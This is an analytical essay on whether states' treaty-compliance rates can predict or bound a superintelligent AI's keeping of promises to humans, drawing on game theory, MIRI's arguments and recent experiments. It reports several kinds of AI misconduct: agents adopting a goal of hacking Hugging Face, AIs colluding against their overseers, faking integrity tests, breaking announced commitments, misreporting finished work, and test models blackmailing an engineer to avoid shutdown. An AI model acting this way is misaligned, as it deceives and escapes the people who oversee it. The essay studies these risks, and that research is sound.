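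Large numbers of AI agents can also take up a plan together. In July 2026, hundreds of them adopted the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, after another AI agent gave them that goal. Lionel Levine's *Math for AI safety* (2026) cites the incident as a reason to take talk of AI goals seriously. The incident is also a reason not to count on dissent among copies, although it doesn't show how a superintelligent AI would organize itself.

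One copy of an AI can break a promise that the AI as a whole means to keep. If the AI promises never to interfere with human government, a single copy that interferes breaches the promise. If 1,000 copies each independently have a 0.1 per cent chance of interfering, the chance that at least one does is about 63 per cent. States have the same problem with soldiers who fire across a border without orders, and they can punish the soldier and apologize. An AI could, if it wanted to, shut down the offending copy.

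An AI made up of many copies of one mind should comply more reliably than a state when it wants to keep a promise, because no rival coalition is waiting to take office. It should comply less reliably when it would gain from a breach, because nobody inside it is likely to object. The government is mostly worried about the second situation, so on balance this feature is a reason to trust the AI less.

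### Goals that vary with context

An AI model can act on different aims in different settings. An instance that accepts a deal in a conversation about deals may treat the deal as irrelevant when asked to run a factory. It may not be clear which of its aims led it to promise. Levine writes that agency comes in degrees, and wants mathematicians to define goals and beliefs precisely enough to measure them in an AI. Beliefs matter as much as goals. In Levine's example, a well-intentioned delivery drone will set a pizza down in traffic if its map marks a highway as the customer's address. Similarly, an AI could intend to give people a tenth of its resources but be wrong about what it controls.

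Governments can be inconsistent too, as when one ministry ignores a promise made by the trade ministry. But they keep the treaty's text and employ lawyers to remind the other ministry of it. Developers could copy part of this arrangement by giving every instance of the AI the text of the agreement.

MIRI's article on *If Anyone Builds It* predicts that weaker AIs will keep some of their deals, particularly if developers have trained them to talk like honourable people and this "mask" still controls much of what they do. It predicts that the mask will fail once the AI becomes superintelligent. Nobody has observed a superintelligent AI, so this second prediction rests on a theory of how training works. Whether training can make an AI honest is a separate dispute.

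Goals that shift with context should make AIs, especially early ones, less likely than states to comply. A superintelligent AI may be much more consistent, which would remove one cause of accidental breach, but it could also break the agreement consistently.

### Successors and the promise made at four

Even a sincere promise might not last, because the AI that has to keep it may differ greatly from the one that made it. MIRI's If Anyone Builds It recommends regarding the weaker AI and the smarter one it becomes as different persons, and doubts that the first can necessarily bind the second. It compares the promise to one made at the age of four, which most adults don't feel obliged to keep. It urges caution about this comparison and draws only one point from it, that sincerely making a deal while immature is different from deciding later, with more context and clearer reasoning, whether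 the deal still applies.

The comparison fails in other ways. Adults excuse a four-year-old's promise largely because the child couldn't have understood it. An AI able to negotiate with a government would probably understand the terms, perhaps better than the government did. A child also can't choose what kind of adult to become, while an AI might test its successors and reject those that would drop the deal. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* describes several such commitments that may be available to AIs but not to people. An AI could give itself a particular goal through finetuning (further training of an existing model), or delegate its later decisions to a successor trained to follow a particular decision theory.

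A state's promise can also bind people who did not make it. Nobody now in office signed the North Atlantic Treaty of 1949, but its members' governments still regard themselves as bound by it. They inherit the obligation through a practice that their partners insist on. An AI's successors would need a similar practice of their own, and people's insistence would have less effect as the gap between human and AI capabilities grew.

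The AI may also have many more successors than a state has governments. A state that changes its government every four years goes through ten handovers in forty years. If a promise has a 99 per cent chance of surviving each handover, independently of the others, it has about a 90 per cent chance of surviving all ten. An AI that replaced itself every month would go through 480 handovers in the same period, and at the same rate the promise would have less than a 1 per cent chance of surviving them all. To match the state, the AI's promise would need about a 99.98 per cent chance of surviving each handover. The AI might achieve that by checking its successors far more thoroughly than voters check candidates, but only if it wanted them to keep the promise.

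Suppose it does want to. MIRI's article describes a laboratory and its AI that both know a reckless rival is two months from building a superintelligence that would destroy them all. Both would gain from a deal that held, although Gibler and Nieman's finding about alliances formed during conflict is discouraging for a deal made under such pressure. The AI might even be able to bind itself, but the laboratory still couldn't tell whether it had done so or was lying or mistaken about its future self.

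The article compares the laboratory to someone buying a used car for $8,000. A working car is worth $10,000 to the buyer and a broken one nothing, so the purchase makes sense only if the car has more than an 80 per cent chance of working. If the dealers know which cars work and can see that the buyer doesn't, they offer the broken ones, and the chance falls below 80 per cent, so honest dealers lose their sales too.

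Successors and self-modification should therefore make an AI less likely than a state to keep its agreements. They probably reduce compliance more than changes of government do. The main exception would be an AI whose successors people could check for themselves.

### Commitment through inspection

An AI's mind is a set of files, and someone able to understand them could work out what the AI would do, whereas no state can inspect a foreign leader's mind. This would give the AI a reason to bind itself even if nobody could punish it later. Suppose that staying under human control is worth 1 to the AI, release followed by payment is worth 90, and release without payment is worth 100. If people can tell whether the AI will pay, and release it only if it will, it does best by becoming an AI that will pay, and gets 90 instead of 1. If they can't tell, it does best by only appearing to be such an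 AI, and gets 100.

Even imperfect inspection could give an AI reason to bind itself. If people catch a non-payer with probability q and never wrongly reject a payer, planning not to pay is worth 100 − 99q on average, which is less than the 90 from planning to pay once q exceeds about 0.1. The threshold is low because paying takes only a tenth of the 100. An AI that could fool its inspectors more than about nine times in ten would have no such reason to bind itself.

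The best worked-out theory of this concerns programs that read each other's source code before playing a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. CliqueBot, an early solution, cooperates only with a program whose code is identical to its own. No opponent can exploit it, but two CliqueBots that differ by one character will defect against each other. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) proposes a program that responds to its opponent's behavior rather than its exact code. This is FairBot, the program from the discussion of reputation, which cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will.

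When two FairBots meet, each one's choice seems to depend on the other's. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, rules out mutual defection, even though that outcome looks as consistent as mutual cooperation. Let A be the statement that both FairBots cooperate.

1. Anyone who reads the two programs can see that if a proof of A exists, each FairBot will find the proof it needs and cooperate.
2. The programs' own system of arithmetic can follow that reasoning. It can therefore prove "if A is provable, then A is true".
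3. Löb's theorem states that whenever such a system can prove "if A is provable, then A is true", it can also prove A itself.
4. A proof of A therefore exists. Both FairBots find it, and both cooperate.

If the system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. This requires no punishment, and the two programs interact only once.

A real program can't search for proofs forever. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), Andrew Critch considered a FairBot that searches only for proofs up to a fixed length. Two such programs defect if the limit is too low and cooperate if it is high enough. According to Levine, how high it has to be is still an open problem. Levine also reports that Duclaux and colleagues have checked this kind of cooperation in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step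 of a proof.

### Why people cannot take FairBot's place

FairBot's method requires each side to understand the other well enough to prove what it will do. Two superintelligent AIs might manage this or come close, but people cannot yet do it even with current AIs. Levine writes that the engineers who build an AI often can't follow its thinking except by reading the text it produces as it reasons. The investigators of the Hugging Face incident relied on such text, but newer models increasingly reason without producing any. Levine also describes running the opponent's code to see what it does. This would not help people either, because a simulation of a superintelligent AI would itself be a superintelligent AI, and the test would have to reproduce a time when the AI no longer needed people.

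People would also have to predict the behaviour of a superintelligence that doesn't exist yet. An early AI may honestly believe that it will keep the agreement, so finding that belief in its files would not be enough. *If Anyone Builds It* points out that people would need to work out what superintelligence the AI will become and how that superintelligence will decide whether to keep the agreement. The AI could offer them tools for this, but they would have no independent way to check the tools. MIRI's writers add that no known theorem about an AI's behaviour is both provable in an unpredictable world and strong enough to guarantee that the AI will be good for people.

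People's own conduct also matters because, according to MIRI, an AI's promise would have force only if people really would refuse to release an AI that was going to break it. Barasz and colleagues noticed that FairBot cooperates even with a program that always cooperates, although it could safely defect. They therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it and would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself, but defects against the program that always cooperates. A government that would release any AI that made the right promise resembles that program.

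Inspection could thus raise compliance between AIs above anything states have achieved. But it gives no reason to expect higher compliance with a human–AI agreement until people can reliably read the AI's mind, and it may give a reason to expect lower compliance. Levine warns that AIs that are transparent to one another could collude against the people they work for, in ways that people could neither match nor detect. AIs could also use binding commitments to make demands. In *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, one AI can lock in a demand for 50 per cent of a resource while another locks in a demand for 70 per cent, which may lead to a fight that neither can back out of.

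### AIs that hold states to their treaties

Some writers hope to use AI to make states' promises more reliable. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes that states deploy AI agents designed to follow instructions loyally unless doing so would violate a designated treaty. These agents would refuse to help their government break the treaty, much as dissenting officials might. The treaty would largely enforce itself, although states would still have to settle who interprets it and how to verify that each other's agents follow it.

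One problem the article addresses closely resembles the government's. A state that leads in AI might promise to share the benefits with other states, but they would worry that it would stop once it was far ahead. Treaty-following agents could make that promise credible, and past compliance rates would then understate how reliable states had become. In this proposal, however, the state makes the promise and uses the AI to keep it. In a human–AI agreement the AI makes the promise, so assuming that it will follow the text presupposes that it keeps agreements, which is the question. The article also raises the concern that agents will exploit loopholes. An AI that owed people a tenth of everything it controlled might, for example, reduce its debt by handing most of its resources to another system.

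*Freeing Thucydides*, a short essay that its author labels speculative, goes further. Its title refers to the "Thucydides trap", a name for Fearon's commitment problem between a rising state and a declining one. Rival powers have never had an enforcer they could all trust with enough weapons to hold them to their treaties, and the essay suggests that AIs could fill this role. Rival states' AIs could inspect each other's weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model behaves), hold weights in joint custody, or train a successor together and give it control of the weapons. States could then make and keep deals that have never been possible.

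The essay concedes that weights alone don't reveal how a model will behave, that one side could sabotage the joint successor, and that every method of verification needs verifying. It replies that the parties need only enough assurance to prefer the deal to the alternative, which may be war. A reader objected that rising stakes could make the uncertainty intolerable and lead to war before anyone reached a deal. The essay acknowledges that faster change makes commitment harder, but gives no strong reason to think that means of enforcement will arrive in time.

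For states, such an enforcer would be a third party. In a human–AI agreement, people would need one AI to enforce another's promise, and they would have to trust the enforcer without being able to read it. According to the essay, any settlement would probably reflect who holds power when it is made, so people might get the best terms by setting up the enforcer while they could still switch both AIs off.

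## Whether the rates set an upper bound

Most of the differences between states and a superintelligent AI seem to make the AI less likely to keep agreements. States at least have neighbours to fear and partners to lose. Someone could therefore argue that the AI won't keep its word more often than states do, which would make their compliance rate an upper bound even if it is useless as an estimate of the AI's.

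### What a ceiling requires

One downward difference doesn't make a ceiling, because another difference may push compliance up by more. Suppose states and superintelligent AIs made the same promises in matching circumstances. Let r be the share that states keep, L the share that states would keep and AIs would break, and G the share that states would break and AIs would keep. The AIs then keep a share

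q = r − L + G,

and r is an upper bound on q only if L is at least as large as G. If every difference counts against the AI, G is zero and the bound holds. Anyone who admits that some differences favour the AI has to say something about their size as well as their direction.

The rate also limits how large L and G can be. If states keep 75 per cent of their promises, the AI can lose at most 75 points and gain at most 25. If states keep 14 per cent, it can lose at most 14 points and gain at most 86. A low rate is therefore a more alarming upper bound, but much harder to defend.

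In one respect, an upper bound is easier to establish than an estimate. A promise lasts only if the AI keeps it through every test, so its chance of lasting can't exceed the AI's chance of keeping it through the hardest one. If the AI has at most a 75 per cent chance of keeping the promise in some year when nobody can enforce it, the promise has at most a 75 per cent chance of lasting, whether or not the tests are independent. The bound therefore doesn't depend on the early years, when the AI might be more reliable than any state.

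### The argument for a ceiling

The argument has four premises:

1. States keep agreements because of future dealings, enforcement, domestic constraints and human norms about keeping one's word.
2. Each of these is weaker in a superintelligent AI, or absent.
3. The AI has no new reason to comply.
4. The AI does not escape any important cause of breach by states.

If all four are true, G is zero and the AI keeps its agreements no more often than states do.

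MIRI's article on If Anyone Builds It is the fullest defence of the claims that the old reasons for keeping agreements fail and that no new ones replace them. MIRI considers a deal much like the government's, made with a young AI that doesn't care at all what people want. It expects the AI to break its promise, having neither a sense of honour nor a practical reason to keep it.

MIRI's argument about honour begins by asking why people evolved feelings about keeping a bargain after the other party has done its share and has nothing more to offer. The usual explanation is that a good reputation brings more bargains later. But those benefits are distant, and genes that make people keep their word only when their reputation is at stake are hard to evolve. A general dislike of lying and cheating was easier to evolve, and human honour is the resulting shortcut. Developers train AIs by gradient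 descent, which adjusts a model's internal numbers in small steps to improve its performance, and MIRI doubts that this process would find the same shortcut. A capable AI would still keep promises when doing so was useful, just as it could investigate surprising things without the curiosity that makes people enjoy murder mysteries.

MIRI adds that even human honour has limits. The anthropologist Donald Brown lists promises among the things found in nearly all cultures, but keeping deals with strangers is not universal. If training did give an AI some preference about promises, MIRI expects the mature AI to satisfy it in a strange way that doesn't benefit people, much as people satisfy evolved tastes with ice cream.

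A superintelligent AI would face no punishment for a breach, but it might still have had a practical reason to become a promise-keeper earlier, if that had been the only way to win its release. MIRI's used-car argument is meant to rule this out. A buyer who can't tell working cars from broken ones can't reward the dealers who sell working ones. *Can't we make the AI promise to be friendly?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, applies this to AI, arguing that people would treat future betrayers and future keepers alike, so an AI gains nothing by being a keeper. Suppose, as before, that staying under human control is worth 1 to the AI, being released and keeping its promise 90, and being released and breaking it 100. If people release either kind of AI with probability 0.3, a keeper can expect 27.7 and a betrayer 30.7. The betrayer stays ahead as long as there is any chance of release.

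MIRI thinks a realistic AI would be like a car dealer who is honest with mechanics but cheats everyone else. It might keep its word to another superintelligence that could read its mind, yet break its word to people, without being inconsistent. If so, a good record of AIs keeping agreements with each other would be weak evidence that an AI would keep one with humans.

MIRI gives reasons for its account of human honour, for the lack of punishment and for people's inability to tell those who will keep agreements from those who will betray them, but it assumes the rest. It stipulates in its example that the AI is indifferent to people. Nobody has been able to test its predictions that gradient descent will miss the human shortcut and that honourable habits in weaker AIs will fail in a superintelligence.

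The article's notes also include cases that are awkward for its argument. People often cooperate when they won't meet again, and many rulers in history generously rewarded even foreign supporters. MIRI attributes such conduct to human honour and culture, which an AI might lack. That reply is consistent, but it makes the argument depend heavily on whether the AI has anything like honour.

### Do these reasons explain why states comply?

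Nieman and Gibler's work casts doubt on domestic constraint, one item in the first premise. In *Why Democracies Aren't More Reliable Alliance Partners*, published by IGCC, a University of California institute that studies conflict, they attribute alliance reliability to strategic surroundings and opportunities to renege instead.

This objection does not weaken the argument much, because a defender can drop domestic constraint from the list and point out that a superintelligent AI would have more opportunity to break agreements than any state has had.

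Treaty compliance rates are a more reliable upper bound for promises an AI would rather not keep than for promises it could keep easily. An AI that had no use for the last tenth of its resources would need no special reason to hand it over, and might keep a promise to do so more regularly than states keep their treaties.

### Could an AI have honour?

The best case against MIRI's position on honour is *Honorable AI*, an online essay that proposes finding a trustworthy AI of roughly human ability and offering it half the universe if it prevents anyone from building dangerous AI for a thousand years and leaves the other half to people. The essay describes an agent that would keep such a promise without any threat of punishment, because it never lies and can make commitments that hold. When asked whether it will do its part once free, the agent can truthfully say no, or it can turn itself into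 an agent that will do its part and truthfully say yes. If it prefers the deal to nothing, it says yes and later does what it promised.

According to the essay, some people are honourable in this way, even towards aliens, and honour is far more common among possible minds than human values are. The plan depends on the AI's promise. An honourable AI might have no special concern for people, but it would treat them well because it had said it would.

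The essay concedes that most people who are honourable in ordinary life would probably not stay honourable in such a strange situation, and that the promise might have to hold through a million years of subjective experience. The author also expects that AIs trained on tests of integrity would overwhelmingly fail to act honourably when it mattered. The author considers large simulated evolutions as another source of candidates, and suggests that learning to make an honourable AI might take a century. If superintelligence arrives sooner, the essay gives little reason to expect the AI that makes the promise to be honourable.

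*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models departed from their own announced choices in about 56.6 per cent of scenarios. Nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, played six games in groups of three to five. The models saw everyone's announcements and then chose in private. In one game, diners split a bill equally, so each is tempted to order an expensive meal after announcing a cheap one.

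This 43 per cent is hard to compare with the figures for alliances because the experimenters assigned the announcements, so the models were breaking promises they had not chosen to make. Some of the broken promises also did the group no harm. In most cases the model's written reasoning did not mention that it was breaking a promise, which may mean that it never treated the announcement as one.

A later experiment gives even less support for a single AI rate. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had three models write a private plan, make a public announcement and then act, over ten rounds. The same model could be perfectly honest in one game and break nearly all its announcements in another. When models broke their word, they had usually planned to. Some models treated announcements as binding, while others treated them as mere talk. Today's models thus have no general habit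 of keeping their word when breaking it carries no penalty, although a superintelligent AI might differ from them as much as it differs from states.

### Could an AI have new reasons to comply?

*Honorable AI* suggests a few practical reasons, which MIRI leaves out, for an AI to keep its agreements. The AI may later want to live among others who expect it to be truthful about its past. It may also suspect that someone is simulating its world to find a trustworthy agent for a larger job, an idea the essay offers as a "funny example". Both reasons work only if those others, or whoever runs the simulation, care how the AI treated people. An AI might give up a tenth of its resources for their good opinion, but there is no evidence that it would.

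Concern for people is a more serious possibility. Mohseni calculates how much concern an AI needs before it would leave people a share x that nobody can force it to leave. Let α, between 0 and 1, be the weight the AI gives to human welfare, κ what it could produce for its own goal with all available resources, and b the welfare people had before AI. If the share x would restore that level, the AI prefers leaving it to taking everything when

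α ≥ κx/(κx + b).

In Mohseni's example, b is about 0.63, and a tenth of all resources is enough to restore it if AI has made resources ten times as productive for people. The AI needs a weight of about 0.14 when κ = 1, 0.94 when κ = 100, and more than 0.999 when κ = 10,000. Mohseni warns that these numbers depend on the units used to measure each side's gains. The required weight rises with κ whatever the units, provided that the AI's goals are insatiable. An AI whose goals could be fully satisfied would need only limited concern for people, and it might keep its agreement more reliably than any state.

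Mohseni accepts the objection that, with growth, supporting people will take only a small share of resources, but replies that this gives an indifferent AI no reason to support them. Once people had lost their power, law could provide a reason only if another AI, or a constraint inside the same AI, enforced it.

Mohseni's model comes closest to showing that every difference between a superintelligent AI and states would make the AI less likely to comply. The share people receive in a bargain never rises when the AI becomes more independent, when conflict becomes more costly to people, or when the AI gains bargaining power, and Mohseni assumes that all of these happen as capability grows. But the model compares an AI with a less capable AI that cares equally about people, while the upper-bound claim compares an AI with states. An AI that cared more about people than states care about their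 treaty partners could start with a higher compliance rate than states and still have a higher one after its rate fell a long way.

### Causes of breach that an AI might escape

A superintelligent AI might avoid the causes of breach that Chayes and Chayes emphasize. It could draft clearer terms, could always give up a tenth of what it had, and might foresee most changes. Keeping its promise also wouldn't require sending anyone into battle.

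These advantages could raise an AI's compliance rate above that of states. Suppose a third of states' breaches come from causes that would not affect an AI. If states keep 75 per cent of their promises, the AI gains about 8 percentage points, and the states' rate is still an upper bound if the AI breaks at least one in nine of the promises that states keep. If states keep only 14 per cent, the AI gains about 29 points, so its rate would be about twice theirs even if it broke every promise that they keep. With states at 14 per cent, the AI's rate is certain to exceed theirs if it avoids more than about one in six of their breaches.

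The reply is that capacity helps only a party that wants to comply. More money would help a bankrupt debtor pay, but it would not change the conduct of a rich swindler. If MIRI is right about honour, the AI's competence adds almost nothing to its compliance and G stays near zero, but G could be large if MIRI is wrong.

Selection could lead even an honourable population of AIs to breach an agreement, a cause that has no close parallel among states. If the AI exists in many variants, and those that keep more resources multiply faster, variants that hand over the tenth lose ground to those that keep it. In Mohseni's model, the compliant variants prevail only if the expected penalty for violators is at least a tenth of their resources. The expected penalty is the chance of detection times the share of resources removed. If monitors catch half the violators and take half of what they have, it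 is a quarter, which is enough. If the monitors come from the same population of AIs, however, detection weakens as violators spread among them. With the same starting figures, violators take over once they exceed 60 per cent of the population.

### Which rate would be the ceiling?

Even someone who accepts the whole argument has to choose among the published rates, which run from the 74.5 per cent in Leeds, Long and Mitchell's *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability* to about 14 per cent for defence pacts after 1945. Narrowing the class further, to the most powerful state since 1945, leaves the five American tests that Storm describes, none of which counts as a success. An upper bound of zero would mean that the AI was certain to break its word. Storm regards the American record as a puzzle, since most of the alliances survived, and the record reflects the method of counting more than the reliability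 of American promises.

A ceiling also has to allow for chance. If the tests were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for six successes in 43 tests would run from about 7 to 27 per cent. Because they are not independent, the true range is wider. A cautious forecaster would set the ceiling at the top of that range rather than at the observed rate of 14 per cent.

Whether each figure holds as an upper bound depends on how convincing MIRI's case is. Suppose a forecaster gives the AI a 2 per cent chance of keeping its promise if MIRI is right and a 90 per cent chance if it isn't. The overall estimate is below 75 per cent if the forecaster gives MIRI's account more than about a 17 per cent chance of being right, but below 14 per cent only if that chance is more than 86 per cent. At that level of confidence, the estimate depends almost entirely on the theory about the AI's motives,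 and the treaty record adds little.

A ceiling of 75 per cent can still help someone decide whether to refuse a deal. MIRI's car buyer needs more than an 80 per cent chance that the $8,000 car works, so a ceiling of 75 per cent is enough reason to turn it down. If the car cost $3,000, the buyer would need only a 30 per cent chance, and the true chance could be above or below that. The government's choice likewise depends on how much it would lose from a breach compared with what it would gain from payment.

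States tend to make promises that are easy to keep, which strengthens the argument. Downs and colleagues compare this to a school orchestra whose rehearsals have been cut by 75 per cent. A school board member counts the orchestra's mistakes, finds as few as in a rival district, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestra may have switched to easier pieces, playing Haydn instead of Mahler. Downs and colleagues call the difficulty of a treaty its depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

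In their example of a tariff treaty, deeper cuts quickly require more punishment. With tariffs at 100 per cent, the threat of two periods of retaliation can sustain a 5 per cent cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation can sustain a cut of only about 37 per cent. If a tenth of everything is a deep promise for the AI, it should be compared with states' deep promises, which they probably keep less often than the overall rate suggests. The overall rate would then still be a valid ceiling, but a loose one. Attackers may also avoid the most reliable alliances, so the alliances tested by war may be less reliable than alliances in general, which is another reason not to use the 14 per cent figure as a ceiling.

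### An average and a single AI

An upper bound on a group's average does not limit every member of the group. Suppose nine in ten superintelligent AIs each have a 5 per cent chance of keeping a promise, and the tenth has a 95 per cent chance. The average is 14 per cent, yet one AI in ten is far more reliable than states are in any of the published estimates. A government should still use 14 per cent unless it can reliably tell which kind it faces.

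*Honorable AI* relies on this possibility, since it proposes to make or find an unusual AI rather than trust a typical one. But finding one would take an extremely strict test. Suppose one candidate in a thousand is honourable, and a test passes 90 per cent of the honourable candidates and 1 per cent of the others. A candidate that passes has only about an 8 per cent chance of being honourable. To raise that chance to 75 per cent, the test would have to pass no more than about three in 10,000 of the dishonourable candidates. Dishonourable candidates that knew about the test would also have a strong incentive to fake their answers.

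## Whether the rates set a lower bound

Some of the differences between states and a superintelligent AI favour the AI. It couldn't lose an election, it would rarely misread a treaty, and it would not have to send soldiers to die for an ally. Someone could therefore argue that it would keep its word at least as often as states do, which would make their compliance rate a lower bound. The argument has five premises:

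1. Many breaches by states come from changes of leadership, misjudgement, ambiguous wording, incapacity or the high cost of fighting.
2. A superintelligent AI would be largely free of these causes.
3. Keeping its promise could cost it a tiny share of its resources.
4. People could build or choose an AI that keeps its word.
5. The AI has no new reason to breach.

States' compliance rates are a lower bound on the AI's only if avoiding states' causes of breach raises its compliance at least as much as lacking their reasons to comply lowers it. The argument's premises mostly concern the causes of breach. An AI that no longer feared retaliation or needed trade would comply less often than before, even if it had acquired no new reason to breach. The argument therefore works only if how little the AI gives up by keeping its promise, or a sense of honour, makes up for the loss of those incentives.

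Even a true lower bound for each test may be little help in predicting whether an AI will keep a promise that has to last. Suppose the AI owes four payments and will miss exactly one, with each equally likely to be the one it misses. Its chance of making any given payment is 75 per cent, about as often as states kept their alliance promises before 1945, but it has no chance of keeping the whole promise. For a promise of a hundred payments, the lower bound for each would have to be 99.75 per cent to guarantee a 75 per cent chance of making them all, however the payments are related.

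### Fewer accidental breaches

Nobody has measured what share of states' breaches comes from accidents and incapacity. If states keep 75 per cent of their promises and an AI would avoid half of their breaches, its compliance rate rises by 12.5 percentage points. The states' rate then fails as a lower bound if the AI breaks more than one in six of the promises that states keep. The rate of 14 per cent for defence pacts after 1945 is much easier to defend as a lower bound, but a government would learn little from knowing that the AI had at least a 14 per cent chance of keeping an agreement.

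Large shifts in power, which Leeds linked to broken alliances, count against the AI. Current AIs are also sometimes unable to keep their promises. *Empty Commitments* (2026) studies AI agents that promise things they can't do. An agent's abilities depend on how it is deployed, and the paper measures whether the agent knows what they are. An agent with no memory between conversations, for example, can't keep a promise to remember something next week. Other 2026 studies that the paper cites found agents that falsely claimed to have finished work, or wrote reports that didn't match the logs of their actions.

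A superintelligent AI would presumably know its own abilities far better than a state knows its own. It could still misjudge what it would become after many rounds of self-improvement, and that kind of misjudgement matters most for a promise without a time limit.

### A promise that costs little

The government in the opening example asks for a tenth of the AI's resources, but it could ask for a thousandth or a billionth. A promise to give up so little seems much easier to keep than a promise to defend an ally, which may mean losing an army.

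How much this helps depends on how the AI values additional resources. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AIs so that each additional dollar is worth less to them than the one before. Such an AI would prefer a certain $40 to an even chance of $100 or nothing. The proposal uses the utility function

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw),

where w is the AI's wealth and α sets how quickly additional wealth loses value. Take an AI with α = 0.01 per dollar that has an even chance of taking over the universe and would be left with nothing if it failed. People offer to pay it for cooperating, and it thinks there is a 51 per cent chance that they will honour the offer. It accepts about $394, which comes to roughly 10 cents a day if it discounts future payments by 10 per cent a year. An AI that valued every dollar equally would want more than half the universe, even if it fully trusted the offer.

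In that example people pay the AI, but the same function can describe an AI that owes people a tenth. Let W be everything the AI controls, and let f be the chance that people respond to a breach by taking all of it. The AI does at least as well by paying when

1 − e^(−0.9αW) ≥ (1 − f)(1 − e^(−αW)).

| αW | Smallest chance of losing everything that makes it worth paying |
|---|---|
| Near 0 (every dollar is worth about the same) | 10% |
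| 1 | 6% |
| 5 | 0.4% |
| 10 | 0.008% |

In the bottom row, the AI pays even if people have only about one chance in 13,000 of punishing it. Because αW rises as the AI grows richer, growth makes this AI easier to deter, whereas it makes an AI that wants as much as possible harder to deter. That growth makes this AI easier to deter is the best reason to think a low cost could support a lower bound.

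But if f is zero, the AI gains by breaching whatever its α, because a little more wealth is always worth something to it. Forethought accepts that small payments would not restrain AIs nearly certain that a rebellion would succeed. The proposal is mainly for earlier AIs, which people could pay to reveal goals their developers did not intend, or to help make later AIs safe. Forethought also warns against making an AI too averse to risk, since it might then steal $10 with 99 per cent certainty instead of waiting for a 51 per cent chance of $394.

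An AI may find an agreement easy to break even if keeping it would mean giving up very little. A rich shopper who can easily afford a newspaper can also easily steal one when the shop is empty. An AI that wants all resources would still gain from withholding the last billionth of them.

The small share of resources the AI would give up matters much more if it has some other motive to keep its word, because a weak motive would then be enough. Suppose keeping a promise is worth as much to the AI as a thousandth of its resources. It would break a promise that required giving up a tenth of them and keep one that required a ten-thousandth. If the government believed that the AI had such a motive, it could make the agreement more reliable by asking for less, which a state that needs an ally's army usually can't do.

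### How common honourable minds might be

The online essay that suggests offering an honourable AI half the universe tries to estimate how often such a motive would arise. Its author starts from the belief that some people would keep an enormous promise to strange aliens who could never punish them. The estimate then runs as follows:

1. Imagine simulating evolution on a great many planets and picking one creature of about human intelligence at random.
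2. On at least one planet in a hundred, the creatures would be at least as suited to keeping such promises as humans are.
3. At least a hundred people alive today would keep the promise to the aliens. That is roughly 10⁻⁸ of humanity.
4. The chance of picking an honourable creature is therefore at least 10⁻² × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁻¹⁰, or one in ten billion.

The author considers this number a rough estimate. A chance of 10⁻¹⁵ would not make the plan look much worse, but a chance below 10⁻¹⁰⁰ would be very surprising.

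Like the inference from treaties, this inference uses a frequency from human experience to set a minimum for other kinds of minds, but it has less data behind it. Nobody has tested whether a hundred such people exist, and the figure of one planet in a hundred is a guess from a single planet. The inference also depends on the choice of reference class. Evolved creatures often have to live with one another, which may favour honour. The author notes that an AI trained by solving mathematical and technical problems could be far less likely to be honourable, and that the first human-level AI may well be trained this way.

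The result is also a different kind of minimum. Honourable minds would be possible even if only one mind in ten billion were honourable, but the lowest published alliance rate is more than a billion times higher than that. At one in ten billion, a randomly chosen AI would almost certainly not be honourable, so the plan relies on people's ability to recognise one that is.

They would do this partly by reading what candidates had written about a puzzle called Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver will rescue a traveller stranded in the desert only in return for money when they reach town. Once they arrive, the traveller has nothing more to gain by paying. The author would look for candidates who had thought carefully about such cases, concluded that they should pay, and kept their promises in the past. People would reject any candidate whose reasoning or honesty was unclear.

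If the test wrongly passed more than about one candidate in ten billion, most of those who passed would be dishonourable. The author thinks a test that accurate might be feasible with something like a century to study each planet. If only one planet in a hundred had suitable creatures and planets were studied one at a time, finding such a planet could take ten thousand years.

The testers would also have to understand the candidates well. Otherwise, rejecting every unclear candidate would eliminate nearly all of them, and those that remained would probably be the ones best at deceiving the testers. To avoid candidates that fake their answers, the author would prefer to discard any simulated world whose inhabitants had worked out that someone was searching for honourable minds. But keeping the inhabitants ignorant of the search could make them less capable and harder for people to understand.

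A well-chosen candidate would still have to remain honourable as it grew. The author expects that most people, if they suddenly gained many ways to improve their minds, would damage their values, perhaps until they saw friends and family much as they now see ants. A careful person near the top of the human range could probably avoid this, at least for a while, and the author thinks it is much easier to improve oneself safely than to make a new mind that is good to others. That is plausible for modest growth. The author mentions one safeguard, a promise not to grow much until the task is finished, but a human–AI agreement has to hold after the AI has become far more capable than people.

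### What training has achieved

Developers might be able to train an AI to be honourable instead of searching for one. This would work only if behaviour learned in training carried over to situations the training never included, and there is now some evidence on how often this happens.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) placed models from Anthropic's Claude family of AI models in fictional dilemmas where the model could, for instance, blackmail an engineer to avoid a shutdown, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 per cent of cases. They then tried several kinds of further training, measuring the amount in tokens, the word fragments that models process.

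| Additional training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the test, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same sort of dilemmas, in which the AI also reasons about its ethics | 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to people who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | About 1% or less |

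The last row is the most encouraging for someone who hopes to train an honourable AI. In that training the model only advised people about their problems, yet it behaved better when the test put it in a dilemma of its own. It also did best on a broader automated audit. Training on dilemmas like those in the test reduced the tested behaviour but not misbehaviour on separate audits, so a developer who relied on the test alone could have thought the problem was solved.

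None of these dilemmas tested whether the model would keep a promise, so they support premise 4 only indirectly. Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude, which suggests that some of the improvement depended on the model playing a character it had learned. A superintelligent AI that had rewritten itself many times might no longer think of itself as that character.

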